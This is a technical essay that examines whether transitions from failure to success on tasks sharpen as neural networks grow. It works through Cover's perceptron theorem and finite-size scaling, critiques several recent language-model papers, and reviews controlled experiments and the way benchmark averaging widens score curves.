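Thomas Cover answered this in 1965 by counting. There are 2^P ways to label the examples. Let C(P, N) be the number of labellings that some setting of the weights gets entirely right. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives it by adding one more example. Any labelling that the perceptron could fit before, it can still fit with at least one of the two labels for the new example. It can fit both if the boundary between yes and no can pass exactly through the new example, because a tiny nudge then puts the example on either side. Forcing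 the boundary through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, so C(P, N−1) labellings allow it. Hence

$$C(P+1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N-1)$$

A single example can have either label, so C(1, N) = 2, and repeating the step gives

$$C(P, N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{i}$$

The derivation assumes only that no N or fewer of the examples are linearly dependent, which is practically certain for random examples with continuous values. Dividing by 2^P gives the chance that the perceptron can fit all of them:

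$$\frac{C(P,N)}{2^P} = \Pr\big[\text{Binomial}(P-1, \tfrac{1}{2}) \le N-1\big]$$

The fraction of labellings of P random examples that a perceptron with N weights can fit equals the chance of getting at most N − 1 heads in P − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With four examples and two weights, this is the chance of at most one head in three tosses, which is one half, so the perceptron can fit 8 of the 16 labellings. The chance is exactly one half whenever P = 2N, so the critical load is two random examples per weight.

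Reading B can be tested by fixing N and varying the number of examples, P. The control variable is r = P/N, its critical value is 2, and the width is about 3.6/√N. Nadler and Fink plotted the curves for several sizes and wrote that "the steepness of the transition increases with system size N". When rescaled with ν = 2, all the curves collapsed onto one. Korutcheva and Tonchev, in *Finite Size Scaling of Perceptron*, found that the steepest point of the curve also moves towards 2 as the perceptron grows, by an amount proportional to 1/N. This shift is much smaller than the width. For a perceptron with 100 weights, the shift is about 0.01 and the width is about 0.36.

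In reading A, the number of examples, P, stays fixed while the number of weights, N, grows. The number of heads averages about P/2, with a standard deviation of about √P/2. The threshold is therefore N = P/2, and the distance from the 10% point to the 90% point is 1.28√P weights, or 1.8/√N as a share of the threshold.

| Random examples (P) | Threshold (N) | Weights at 10% and 90% | Width as a share of the threshold | Width in decades |
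|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 91 and 109 | 18% | 0.079 |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 9,909 and 10,091 | 1.8% | 0.0079 |
| 2 million | 1 million | 999,094 and 1,000,906 | 0.18% | 0.00079 |
| 20 billion | 10 billion | 10 billion ± 91,000 | 0.002% | 0.000008 |

So both readings hold for the perceptron. The last row applies the analogy literally to a network the size of a modern language model. If a task had a threshold of 10 billion weights, a network 0.003% below it would practically always fail, and one 0.003% above it would practically always succeed.

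Majority voting also has ν = 2, yet reading A fails there because the control variable, each voter's reliability p, doesn't depend on the number of voters. Adding voters therefore never moves p through its critical value. In the perceptron, the control variable is P/N, and adding weights lowers it through its critical value of 2. Reading B therefore supports reading A only with a further argument that the control variable depends on network size. If the control variable is the task's demand relative to the network's size, then growing the network moves it through the critical ratio, and the width in decades shrinks as N to the power −1/ν.

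### Carrying the argument over to language models

The strongest case for reading A assumes that each task requires a certain capacity, and that a model can do the task only if it is large enough relative to that requirement. It also assumes that success depends on many parts acting together, so an infinitely large model would switch from failure to success at a definite ratio of size to required capacity, and a finite model would do so over a range that narrows with size. Finally, it assumes that training finds suitable weights whenever they exist, and that the benchmark score measures whether it has found them. Harder tasks would then have larger thresholds and narrower transitions. The perceptron with an ideal learner satisfies all of these conditions, but language models may satisfy none of them.

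When labels are random, a task's demand is the number of examples, because there is no pattern to exploit and the perceptron has to memorise them. Three-digit addition has 810,000 possible questions, and each answer takes 11 binary digits. At two examples per weight, a set of 11 perceptrons could store the whole table with about 4.5 million weights, given suitable inputs. GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters had nearly 3,000 times as many and got only 8% of the sums right. The comparison is rough, because the model also had to learn from a great deal of other text and its training data contained few of the sums. A network that learns how to carry digits also needs far less capacity than one that memorises the table. Nobody knows how to calculate the demand of addition on a language model, so we can't define a critical ratio for it.

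For the transition to sharpen, a larger system must also contain more parts that vary separately. The parts need not be fully independent, since the atoms in a magnet interact too. Suppose every pair of votes in the voting example has a correlation of 0.01. The share of correct votes among n voters then varies as much as it would among n/(1 + 0.01(n − 1)) independent voters, which is never more than 100. With ten thousand voters, the transition is roughly 0.13 wide instead of the 0.013 it would be if they were independent, and adding more voters barely narrows it.

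Training adjusts all the weights of a network together to reduce a single error, so the number of parameters is a poor measure of how many parts vary separately. A skill may depend on only a few components, like the 16 attention heads that account for most of a jump in the Pythia models. If larger models use about the same number, there is no reason to expect the transition to narrow as parameters are added elsewhere.

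A related problem is that, under reading A, parameter count both sets the size of the system and moves it through the transition. With a magnet, a physicist can add more of the same atoms and vary the temperature separately. The double role is not a problem for the perceptron, because Cover's theorem covers every combination of P and N. But larger language models differ from smaller ones in more than parameter count, since they usually have more and wider layers, and often more training data.

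The exponent also depends on the architecture. Nadler and Fink simulated perceptrons with up to 30 inputs whose weights could only be +1 or −1, trying every setting of the weights (about a billion for 30 inputs). They estimated ν at 1.7 for a single layer. When the output was the majority vote of three or five hidden units, the estimates were 1.3 and 1.2, respectively. When it was the product of the hidden units' outputs, the estimate was about 1. Korutcheva and Tonchev argue from a general bound that the width can't shrink faster than 1/√N, which conflicts with exponents near 1. But their bound limits the height of the curve, and it isn't clear that this limits its steepness.

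Even in this simple setting, extrapolating from small networks went wrong. For the single-layer case, Nadler and Fink estimated a critical load of 0.796 examples per weight, with an error of 0.010, and suggested that the accepted theoretical value of 0.833 was wrong. *Comment on "Finite Size Scaling in Neural Networks"* reported that at 0.810 examples per weight, the chance of fitting every example still rose with the size of the network, which suggests that the critical load is higher than 0.810. The comment concludes that one can't extrapolate from such small systems to large ones. A network with 30 weights was too small to locate the transition in a large perceptron, so the same curves are unlikely to give the width of a transition in a language model with billions of parameters.

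### What training finds and what the score records

Cover's theorem is about whether suitable weights exist. Nadler and Fink note that a learning algorithm may fail to find them in any realistic time, and that the average learning time diverges near the critical load. A trained network will therefore tend to succeed only at a larger size than the theorem requires, and the width of its transition will depend on how reliably training finds suitable weights. In the smaller Pythia models, for example, only some seeds learned the repetition task, although every run of a given size had the same capacity.

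The theorem also uses the kind of all-or-nothing scoring that caused the argument over emergent abilities, since the perceptron succeeds only if it gets every one of P examples right. With 20,000 random examples and 9,000 weights, which is 10% below the threshold, the chance of fitting all the examples is practically zero. But by the same theorem, the perceptron can fit 17,600 of them with a probability of 99.9%. It will get about half of the other 2,400 right by luck, for a total accuracy of about 94%. Accuracy therefore doesn't jump sharply at the threshold.

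Reading A doesn't apply here when scoring gives partial credit. In a large perceptron, the best achievable accuracy depends almost entirely on the ratio P/N, so a task with a hundred times as many examples has the same accuracy curve, moved two decades to the right. The transition's width in decades stays constant, as in the scoring argument of the previous section. The sharpening in the table is in the chance of a perfect score, which most benchmarks don't require.

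Memorising coin tosses is also a poor model of answering new questions. When a perceptron learns a real rule from examples, its error on new examples falls gradually as the number of training examples grows. *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron* simulated statistically optimal learning and found that the variation in this error between training sets shrinks towards zero as the network grows. The error therefore behaves something like the share of correct votes. It becomes more repeatable in larger networks, but that alone doesn't make the learning curve steeper.

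Published scores already rule out the literal prediction for at least one task. GPT-3 got partial scores on three-digit addition at two model sizes differing by more than a factor of ten, which a single transition 0.002% wide can't produce.

A defender of the analogy can reply that some sums are harder than others, and that each has its own narrow transition. Nguyen and Barbier (2026) provide theoretical support for this. They analysed how much a student network can learn about a teacher network whose features form a hierarchy, and found that the features become learnable through a sequence of sharp phase transitions. Their argument is heuristic, though they checked it numerically. But if the thresholds of the items in a task are spread evenly over one decade, the transition in the score for the whole task is about 0.8 decades wide, whether each item's own transition is a hundredth of a decade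 wide or a millionth. Sharper transitions in the individual items would then barely change the benchmark curve.

### Recent claims about language models

No single paper seems to have introduced the claim that language models have sharper transitions as their parameter count grows. The clearest early version for a neural network is Nadler and Fink's 1997 remark about steepness, which concerns the storage of random patterns. Three recent papers use similar mathematics for language models. *Phase-Transitional Scaling* also offers finite-size theory as one possible explanation of S-shaped curves, along with percolation, the sudden appearance of connected paths in a random network.

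*Unified Cognitive Consciousness Theory* (Chang, Kaya and Chang, 2025) looks most like a proof that transitions are sharper in larger networks. It treats a language model as a store of patterns and the prompt as evidence about which pattern to use. One of its theorems gives the transition from failure to success a width of order 1/√n, where n is "effective evidence strength". The appendix sets n equal to k, the number of worked examples in the prompt. So even if the theorem is correct, it is about adding examples to the prompt and has no bearing on larger models.

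The proof assumes that the examples are independent, that the model chooses among a fixed number of patterns, and that "anchoring strength", which measures how strongly the prompt favours the right pattern, follows a particular formula. In the theorem, this formula subtracts a log k term, where k is the number of examples, so more examples weaken the anchoring. The version that Chang and colleagues fitted to their data adds the term instead, so the theorem doesn't describe the curve they measured.

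Their data come from Phi-4, a single model with 14 billion parameters, which they tested on two-digit addition in three number bases.

| Number base | Examples needed to reach the midpoint | Reported width, in examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 | 1.21 |
| 8 | 1.83 | 2.05 |
| 9 | 2.91 | 3.74 |

The unfamiliar bases need more examples and have wider transitions. But the reported 90% point for base 10 is 0.64 examples, so a width of 1.21 would put the 10% point at minus 0.57 examples. That is impossible, so at least one of those numbers can't mean what it is supposed to mean. Chang and colleagues leave tests at other parameter scales to future work, so the experiment doesn't show whether the transition narrows with model size.

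*Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (Sun and Haghighat, 2025) compares six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each model continued passages from Wikipedia for 1,024 tokens at a range of temperatures. Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The analysis borrows from the O(N) model, a physical model of magnetism in which arrows with N components interact with their neighbours on a grid. It treats each token as an arrow and calculates an energy for a text from how closely its tokens align.

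At every size, the text turned from sense into nonsense at a temperature of about 1.2. Above that temperature, the energy dropped again in the models with up to 3 billion parameters but stayed high in those with 7 billion or more. Sun and Haghighat call this a second phase transition, with a threshold of about 7 billion parameters, and take it as a sign that large models can recognise their own nonsense. The energy curve is weak evidence for that. It shows a difference in one statistic of the generated text between neighbouring models 0.37 decades apart in size. Sun and Haghighat did not measure accuracy on any task or the width of either transition.

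Their setup could have tested reading B, because it used temperature as the control variable and included six model sizes. But their analogy treats tokens as the parts of the system, so finite-size scaling would predict a sharper phase change in longer texts, and every text had the same length. The analogy alone doesn't imply that the transition narrows as parameter count grows.

Only Alpay and Kilictas (2026), in *Latent Object Permanence*, write down finite-size scaling with parameter count as the size of the system. Their control variable is depth, the fraction γ of a network's layers that the input has passed through. What changes is "object integrity", m, which is higher when a few components dominate the network's internal activity. They propose that near a critical depth γ_c

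$$m \approx N^{-\beta/\nu}\,F\big((\gamma - \gamma_c)\,N^{1/\nu}\big)$$

where β and ν are positive exponents and F is a function that is the same for every model. This is reading B for a quantity inside the network, and they present it as a hypothesis. The theorems that they do prove are about when activity collapses onto a few directions, and none of them derives this formula.

Alpay and Kilictas examined a few models from different developers, with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. In the 30-billion-parameter model, object integrity jumped from 0.69 to 0.90 near layer 20, about 42% of the way through the network. In an 11-billion-parameter model it rose from 0.63 to 0.81, and in the small models it stayed below 0.75. These figures describe the height of the jump, but the researchers report no widths and estimate neither exponent. A network with about 48 layers also can't show a transition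 narrower than one layer, or 2% of its depth.

The reported values also don't fit the formula well. Object integrity rises with depth at the jump, so F must be an increasing function. Before the critical depth, a larger N then makes both factors smaller, so larger models should have lower integrity there. Reported integrity instead rises from 0.63 at 11 billion parameters to 0.69 at 30 billion. This doesn't support the hypothesis, but it can't refute it either, because the comparison covers only two models, which differ in much besides size.

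## Do controlled experiments show sharper transitions in larger networks?

At least one family of trained networks has narrower transitions at larger sizes. Seidler and Abel measured how much extra noise takes an image classifier from mostly right to mostly wrong. That amount shrank by a factor of about six as the number of parameters grew a thousandfold. This narrowing is evidence for reading B. Whether it also supports reading A depends largely on how far the transition point moves as the network grows.

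### Noise added to images

Seidler and Abel used EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers with eight standard sizes, B0 to B7. Their paper gives the sizes as 5.3 to 66 without a unit, which must be millions of parameters. All eight networks had finished training on clean photographs before the researchers added noise, so the experiment measures how well a trained network withstands noise, not how well it learns from noisy data.

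The experiment adds noise using a method from image generation, which mixes a photograph with random static in up to 5,000 small steps, and varies the number of steps. Under the published schedule, the photograph keeps 35% of its original contrast at step 1,000, 10% at step 1,500 and 3% at step 1,846.

Larger models were generally more accurate, and their accuracy fell more sharply as the noise increased. The critical noise level was the same for all eight models. Seidler and Abel report it as step 1,845.934 in one place and about 2,000 in another, and they give no error estimate for either figure.

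The eight sizes span only 1.1 decades, and Seidler and Abel say that a meaningful power law needs three or four. To extend the range to three decades, they trained smaller EfficientNets, starting at about 10,000 parameters, on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories.

To measure width, they picked two accuracy levels equally far from 0.5, such as 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.8 and 0.2. The width Δ is the difference between the noise levels at which accuracy crosses the two. Plotted against parameter count with both axes logarithmic, the widths fell roughly on a straight line with a slope of 0.27. The paper prints the slope as positive, but the widths shrink, so the relation must be

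$$\Delta \propto N^{-0.27}$$

In the finite-size scaling formula, this exponent is −1/ν, so ν is about 3.7. The perceptron has ν = 2, so its transition narrows much faster.

| Increase in size | Remaining width, perceptron | Remaining width, image classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 32% | 54% |
| 100 times | 10% | 29% |
| 1,000 times | 3% | 15% |

The direction of the effect is more believable than the exponent, which has no error estimate. Seidler and Abel point out that different pairs of accuracy levels give the same slope, and that the points scatter around the line in the same way. This agreement is not independent confirmation, because every pair comes from the same accuracy curves.

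A more serious problem is the accuracy of the small models, which Seidler and Abel describe as very bad. This matters for the width because a model that never gets 90% of the pictures right has no noise level at which its accuracy crosses 0.9, and they don't explain what they did in such cases. They think the low accuracy doesn't matter much, since the aim is to find a trend.

Using raw accuracy would also make weak models' transitions look less sharp than they are. Suppose two models lose accuracy over the same range of noise, along logistic curves of the same shape, but one starts from 95% and the other from 82%. Measured between 80% and 20% accuracy, the weaker model's transition is 1.6 times as wide, only because 80% is so close to its ceiling. That difference would belong under reading C, and rescaling each curve to its own ceiling would remove it.

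The larger models also fit the power law poorly. If the exponent of −0.27 applied to them, B7's transition would be half as wide as B0's, which should be easy to see. But Seidler and Abel call the scaling among these models "not very expressed", and say they trained smaller ones for this reason. The smaller and larger models learned from different pictures, so size may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, the comparison suggests that the narrowing may slow down in larger networks, whereas Seidler and Abel expect the power law to become more exact.

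Even if the exponent is right, it doesn't support reading A. All the models have the same critical noise level, so noisier pictures require a larger network but don't change the width of the transition in decades of N, as in the finite-size formula for noisy images. With ν = 3.7, pictures ten times closer to the critical noise level require a network about 5,000 times larger.

### When the transition point moves with network size

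The transition point does move in a different kind of network, the echo state network, which Matsumura and Haga (2025) studied in *Phase transitions from linear to nonlinear information processing in neural networks*. An echo state network has N randomly connected nodes, and each node updates its state from the other nodes and an incoming signal. The connections never change, and training only sets the weights used to sum the node states into the output.

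The signal was a stream of random bits, and in the main task the network had to report whether the current bit differed from the one k steps earlier, for example ten steps. No weighted sum of the two bits gives the answer, so the nodes have to respond nonlinearly. They respond almost linearly to weak inputs and nonlinearly to stronger ones, so the experiment varied σ, the typical strength of the input weights. The score was r², the squared correlation between the output and the correct answer on new data, so partial success counted.

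With weak inputs, r² was zero. Above a critical strength it rose quickly, and the rise was steeper with 1,000 nodes than with 200. To measure this, Matsumura and Haga fitted a logistic curve in the logarithm of σ, with plateau a and exponent b:

$$r^2 = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-b(\ln \sigma - c)}}$$

The parameter c sets the curve's location, and the curve's width is 1.9/b decades of input strength. For networks with 2,200 or more nodes, the steepest slope grew as N^α, while the input strength at the steepest point, σ₀, fell as N^−β. The fitted α was larger than the fitted β.

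That comparison matters because a steeper slope alone could fall under reading C, if the curve has merely slid to the left on a logarithmic axis. Multiplying the slope by the location removes this effect. From their fitted formulas,

$$\text{steepest slope} \times \sigma_0 = \frac{a(b^2-1)}{4b} \approx \frac{ab}{4}$$

where the approximation holds when b is large. The left side grows as N^(α−β). If the plateau a stays the same, b grows at that rate and the width in decades shrinks at the same rate. Because α is larger than β, reading B holds for echo state networks even on a logarithmic axis.

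Reading A then follows for a limited set of tasks. Keep the input strength fixed and add nodes. The critical strength falls until it drops below the actual strength, and the network goes from failure to success. If the transition is w_σ decades wide in input strength, and ten times as many nodes move its location by β decades, then crossing it takes roughly

$$w_N = \frac{w_\sigma}{\beta} \text{ decades of } N$$

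Tasks with weaker signals need larger networks, where w_σ is smaller, so they have larger thresholds and narrower transitions, which matches reading A. The same rule holds for the perceptron with β = 1, because the number of examples it can fit is proportional to its number of weights. The rule doesn't apply to the image classifiers, because their β is zero.

Reading A therefore requires both that the transition narrow at fixed size and that the transition point move with size at a known rate. Even then, the result covers only tasks that differ in that one control variable. Matsumura and Haga found that both exponents rise with the delay k, which is how far back the network must remember, so tasks that differ only in k sharpen at different rates. There is even less reason to expect arithmetic and translation to sharpen at the same rate.

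An echo state network also differs from a language model in ways that affect this result. Its input weights stay fixed at a chosen strength. Ordinary training can adjust these weights, so it might avoid the transition. N is the number of nodes, not parameters. In these experiments, a network with 2,200 nodes had about 484,000 fixed connections between them and 2,201 trained weights. The number of connections grows as N², so a transition one decade wide in nodes is two decades wide in connections.

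A sharper transition can also be the loss of an ability. When the task was only to repeat an earlier bit, the nearly linear network did best, and stronger inputs made r² fall to zero. This fall was sharper in larger networks.

### More neurons, less data

The transition point can also move when the control variable is the amount of data. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) trained small networks to learn a hidden rule. Each example is a list of d random numbers, and its label is the square of a weighted sum of them. The network is trained on n examples and must find the direction, meaning the relative sizes of the weights in that sum. This is hard because a list and its negative have the same label, so simple averages contain no information about the direction.

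Montanari and Wang varied δ = n/d, the number of examples per dimension. They counted a run as a success if the correlation between the learned direction and the true one was at least 0.5. For each setting, they did 60 runs with different random data and starting points, then fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rates. The curve therefore shows how often training succeeds, not how well a typical network performs.

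With a single neuron and 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions, the success rate went from nearly zero to nearly one at around six examples per dimension. The median correlation jumped from about 0 to about 1 at the same ratio, so the 0.5 cut-off didn't create the transition.

Montanari and Wang's theory predicted a threshold of about 6.0. In the first few steps of training, the network learns nothing about the hidden direction. It can learn the direction later only if there are enough examples for the error surface, at the point those steps reach, to curve downwards along that direction. Montanari and Wang prove the result about curvature, but the link from curvature to successful training rests on a heuristic argument and the simulations.

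Another type of neuron had a threshold of 3.6. A carefully chosen starting point cut the original type's threshold to about a fifth, so the threshold depends on the training procedure as well as the network's capacity. Learning also takes longer near the threshold. In runs with 5,000 dimensions, the jump came after about 100 steps with 15 examples per dimension and about 300 steps with 10.

Montanari and Wang then varied the number of neurons from one to ten. The threshold fell from 6.0 examples per dimension with one neuron to about 3.5 with five. At 4.5 examples per dimension, networks should therefore go from usually failing to usually succeeding as they grow from one neuron to five.

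The rule for w_N gives a rough estimate of the transition's width in the number of neurons. Going from one neuron to five, an increase of 0.70 decades, lowers the threshold by 0.23 decades, so β is about 0.33. A transition 0.1 decades wide in the amount of data would then be about 0.3 decades wide in the number of neurons. This is only an illustration, because Montanari and Wang don't report how the transition's width depends on the number of neurons. They also don't establish whether the threshold keeps falling in larger networks. The experiment therefore shows that the threshold moves, but it can't confirm reading A or B.

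The scoring may explain part of the move. A network with several neurons succeeds if its best neuron has a correlation of at least 0.5. If each of five neurons had an independent 13% chance of reaching 0.5, at least one would reach it about half the time. The neurons aren't independent, because they train together on the same errors, but having more of them still gives the network more chances to succeed.

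### When the problem grows too

In Montanari and Wang's theory, the number of dimensions, d, goes to infinity while the number of neurons stays fixed. A neuron has one weight per dimension, so a larger d adds parameters, but it also makes the problem larger, and the added parameters don't make the network any better at solving it. With 24,000 examples, a neuron with 1,000 weights has 24 examples per dimension and should succeed, while one with 8,000 weights has only three and should fail.

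They also increased both sizes together, from 4 neurons and 400 dimensions to 12 neurons and 1,200 dimensions. The number of trained weights grew ninefold, but the threshold rose slightly, to more examples per dimension. Parameter count alone therefore doesn't determine which way a transition moves, let alone whether it narrows.

The same distinction matters in an experiment closer to language models. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network that most language models use, on an invented language. The language had 900 entities, such as "man" and "telephone", and 18,000 properties, such as "tall". The entities and properties fell into ten classes, and a valid sentence could combine an entity only with properties from its own class. Every training step used new sentences, so the number of steps, which is the control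 variable, also measures the amount of data.

The transformer learned the grammar within about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, its score for combining subjects, verbs and objects correctly jumped from almost zero to perfect. Descriptive properties took longer. After roughly 10,000 steps, the share of correct descriptions began to climb steadily, reaching between 30% and 35%. The researchers estimated that memorised pairs could account for at most 20%, so the transformer must have inferred combinations it had never seen.

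Lubana and colleagues explain this with percolation. In their account, a line connects an entity and a property whenever the two occur in the same sentence. At first the lines form many small clusters. Once the number of lines passes a critical value, a single large cluster appears. If "man" and "lawyer" share some properties, the model can then infer that a lawyer may also have other properties that the model has seen only with "man".

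For E entities and K properties, the critical number of lines is about √(EK). If the explanation is right, quadrupling the number of properties should double the number of training steps needed to reach the transition. The researchers varied K, and when they divided the step counts by √K, the transition points for descriptive properties lined up.

A second ability, putting scrambled descriptive sentences back in order, didn't follow this rule. Its transition points lined up only when divided by K to the power 1.5. With twice as many entities, the exponent was close to 2. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for either exponent.

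Lubana and colleagues rescaled the horizontal axis, which is training data, by the size of the language. Dividing by a constant slides a curve along a logarithmic axis without changing its shape, and they describe the shapes for different numbers of properties as extremely similar. They don't measure widths, but harder versions of the task seem to have later transitions that are about as wide in decades. The result doesn't test reading B, because the transformer stayed the same in these comparisons, and it doesn't test reading A directly, because the horizontal axis isn't parameters.

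Percolation theory gives a reason to expect this. Lubana and colleagues note that the percolation transition sharpens as the number of nodes grows, but what sharpens is the corner where the large cluster first appears. Its later growth remains gradual. In a standard random graph with an average of q lines per node, the share S of nodes in the large cluster satisfies

$$S = 1 - e^{-qS}$$

because a node lies outside the cluster only if none of its lines leads there. S reaches 10% at q = 1.05 and 90% at q = 2.56. The width is 0.39 decades in any very large graph, whether it has a million nodes or a trillion. So even a true phase transition can have a width that doesn't shrink to zero. The analogy with physics supports ever-narrower transitions only if the infinite system would jump straight from failure to success, as the perceptron does.

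### How far the results extend to language models

Echo state networks sharpen with size even under a continuous score, so all-or-nothing scoring can't be the only cause of sharpening. Their transitions also narrow when plotted on a logarithmic axis. The image classifiers probably sharpen too, although the width measurement may exaggerate the effect. Both results support reading B as a real possibility for neural networks, including ones much more complicated than a perceptron.

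The controlled experiments don't give an exponent for language models. GPT-3 has about 2,700 times as many parameters as B7, the largest EfficientNet in the experiment. If the power law held that far, the transition would be about 12% as wide as B7's, but the weak trend from B0 to B7 is a reason to doubt the extrapolation. The power law also describes tolerance to noise in pictures, which has no obvious counterpart in a benchmark of written questions.

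Training also differs, because larger language models are often trained on more text. If a task's transition depends on both size and data, its width in decades of N depends on how fast the data grows with N. The formal-language transformer is the closest of these systems to a language model, but its main results come from changing the language, not the number of parameters.

Using the rule for w_N on language models would require a control variable that applies to many tasks, the width of the transition in that variable at several model sizes, and the rate at which the transition point moves. Task length is a better candidate for the variable than image noise or input strength, which apply to too few tasks, because questions, proofs and programming jobs all have a length.

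## What does a benchmark curve average together?

A benchmark score averages hundreds or thousands of questions, each with its own transition from failure to success. The width of the benchmark's curve therefore depends on both how wide each question's transition is and how far apart the questions' thresholds are. Many published curves also average over model families, and a few average over seeds.

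### The variance rule

Suppose the success rate on each item follows a logistic curve in x = log₁₀ N, from 0 to 1 after correcting for chance. Such a curve has the same shape as a cumulative distribution, the chance that some random number falls below x. If the slope is k, that random number has a standard deviation of

$$s = \frac{\pi}{\sqrt{3}\,k} \approx \frac{1.81}{k}$$

The width is 4.4/k, so it equals about 2.42s.

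Now pick an item at random. Its threshold T varies from item to item with standard deviation τ. Add an independent random number E that has mean zero and standard deviation s, and follows the item's logistic distribution. The benchmark score at x is the chance that T + E falls below x. Variances of independent quantities add, so the benchmark's curve has variance

$$\sigma^2 = s^2 + \tau^2$$

If some items have wider transitions than others, s² is the average of their variances.

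If each item's transition is 0.3 decades wide and the thresholds have a spread of τ = 0.7 decades, then s = 0.3/2.42 = 0.124 and σ² = s² + τ² = 0.015 + 0.490 = 0.505, so σ = 0.71. If the thresholds follow a bell curve, the benchmark's score rises from 10% to 90% over about 2.56σ, or 1.8 decades. The benchmark's transition is therefore six times as wide as each item's, and 97% of its variance comes from the spread in difficulty.

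| Width of each item | Spread of thresholds (τ) | Width of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 decades | 0 | 0.3 decades |
| 0.3 decades | 0.2 decades | 0.6 decades |
| 0.3 decades | 0.7 decades | 1.8 decades |
| 0.03 decades | 0.7 decades | 1.8 decades |
| 1 decade | 0.7 decades | 2.1 decades |

The second benchmark looks three times as sharp as the third only because its items are uniform in difficulty. The same effect can complicate the interpretation of A. If people who write harder benchmarks also choose items of more even difficulty, benchmarks with larger thresholds will have narrower curves even though no item's transition has narrowed. If harder benchmarks mix more levels of difficulty, they could hide a real narrowing of the items' transitions.

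You also can't easily use the rule in reverse to infer item width from σ and τ. In the 1.8-decade example, if you measure σ exactly but estimate τ as 0.68 instead of 0.70, subtracting τ² from σ² gives an item width of 0.5 decades instead of 0.3. An estimate of 0.71 would make the items look almost perfectly abrupt.

### How much items differ

Benchmarks do differ in how evenly hard their questions are. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, analysed 6,612 saved copies of models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, tested on 37,682 questions from ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They used item response theory, a method from human testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. Their formula for a benchmark of n questions is an average of logistic curves:

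$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1+e^{-d_j(a\log C + b - z_j)}}$$

Here C is training compute, a and b convert compute into ability, z_j is the difficulty of question j, and d_j measures how steeply success on that question rises with ability. If a is the ability gained per decade (tenfold increase) of compute, the transition for question j is 4.4/(a d_j) decades wide.

The question difficulties had a standard deviation of 0.55 on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, and 0.19 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Both figures are in units of ability, and dividing by *a* converts them to decades. The low figure for BoolQ doesn't show that it is a sharp benchmark, because the method found no predictable trend with compute there. When models hardly improve on a benchmark, a fit has little basis for separating its easy questions from its hard ones.

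Questions can also differ in how steeply their pass rates rise with model size and where those rates level off, as well as in their thresholds. In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of increasing size and had each one answer every question 100 times. They grouped questions whose pass rates changed with size in the same way. On BBH, a collection of difficult BIG-bench tasks, the groups had different thresholds, slopes and ceilings. The researchers fitted the groups separately and mapped the result to the full benchmark. They used this method to predict a 70-billion-parameter model's scores on eight benchmarks, with an average error of 1.55%.

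Their formula for each group is close to the one for all-or-nothing scoring: the success rate is the exponential of minus a loss that falls as a power law. They fit it to groups because it gives the wrong average for a mixture of questions with different losses. If two questions have losses of 0.1 and 4, a model gets the first right 90% of the time and the second 2%, for an average of 46%. Putting the average loss of 2.05 into the formula gives 13% instead.

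The exponent of 0.94 for GPT-3's three-digit addition has the same problem, because it came from scores averaged over many sums. If some sums are harder than others, the transition for a typical sum is narrower than the 1.4 decades this exponent implies.

### Mixing model families

Plotting models from several developers together adds another source of variation. When Ho and colleagues relate capability to training compute, they give each model its own offset, because some training recipes produce more capability from the same compute. If these offsets, measured in decades, have standard deviation φ and are unrelated to model size, the variance becomes s² + τ² + φ². With φ = 0.3, the transition for the example benchmark widens from 1.8 to 2.0 decades.

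The offsets may well correlate with size, though, since larger models are often newer and better trained. Suppose each tenfold increase in size comes with training improvements equivalent to another half decade of size. Models then cover 1.5 decades of effective size for every decade of actual size, and the 1.8-decade transition shrinks to 1.2. This narrowing comes from the choice of models, and plotting one family at a time would remove it.

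### When easy and hard questions cancel

The variance rule assumes that the success rate on each item never falls as models grow. The benchmark's variance then can't be smaller than the average variance of its items. If performance on some items gets worse before it gets better, the benchmark curve can be sharper than the rule allows.

In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) tested 56 models from 19 families on MMLU and divided its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. They used a version of the Brier score that counts only the listed options, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. As training compute increased, the score on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while the score on the easiest rose, fell and then rose again. These trends roughly cancelled in the overall score up to about 3 × 10²² FLOP.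 The overall score then began to climb quickly because both groups were improving.

One of the easy questions asks which food is made from cacao seeds. Pythia with 70 million parameters gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.37. The 160-million-parameter model gave it 0.71, and the 1-billion-parameter model only 0.32. One of the hard questions asks where heat "doesn't" flow from. Models below the threshold gave an average probability of 0.29 to an option that would be correct without the negation, and 0.18 to the correct one.

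A hypothetical benchmark, with half easy questions and half hard ones, shows how cancellation between the two halves makes the transition in the total score sharper. Scores are corrected for chance, so a negative score is worse than guessing.

| Parameters | Easy half | Hard half | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion | 20% | −20% | 0% |
| 10 billion | 10% | −10% | 0% |
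| 30 billion | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 100 billion | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 300 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If we join the points with straight lines on a logarithmic axis, the easy half first reaches 10% at 1.7 billion parameters and 90% at 74 billion, a width of 1.6 decades. The hard half has a width of 1.05 decades. The whole benchmark has a width of 0.9 decades, less than either half, because the early progress on easy questions doesn't show in the total.

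It is less certain that real benchmarks behave this way. Wu and Lo ranked the questions using the same below-threshold models whose trends they then plotted, which could create part of the pattern. If these models are only guessing, and models of some sizes guess more confidently than others, the questions they happen to guess right will be grouped as easy and give that group a hump at those sizes, while the ones they guess wrong will give the hard group a dip. Ranking the questions with one set of models and plotting the trends of another would remove this effect.

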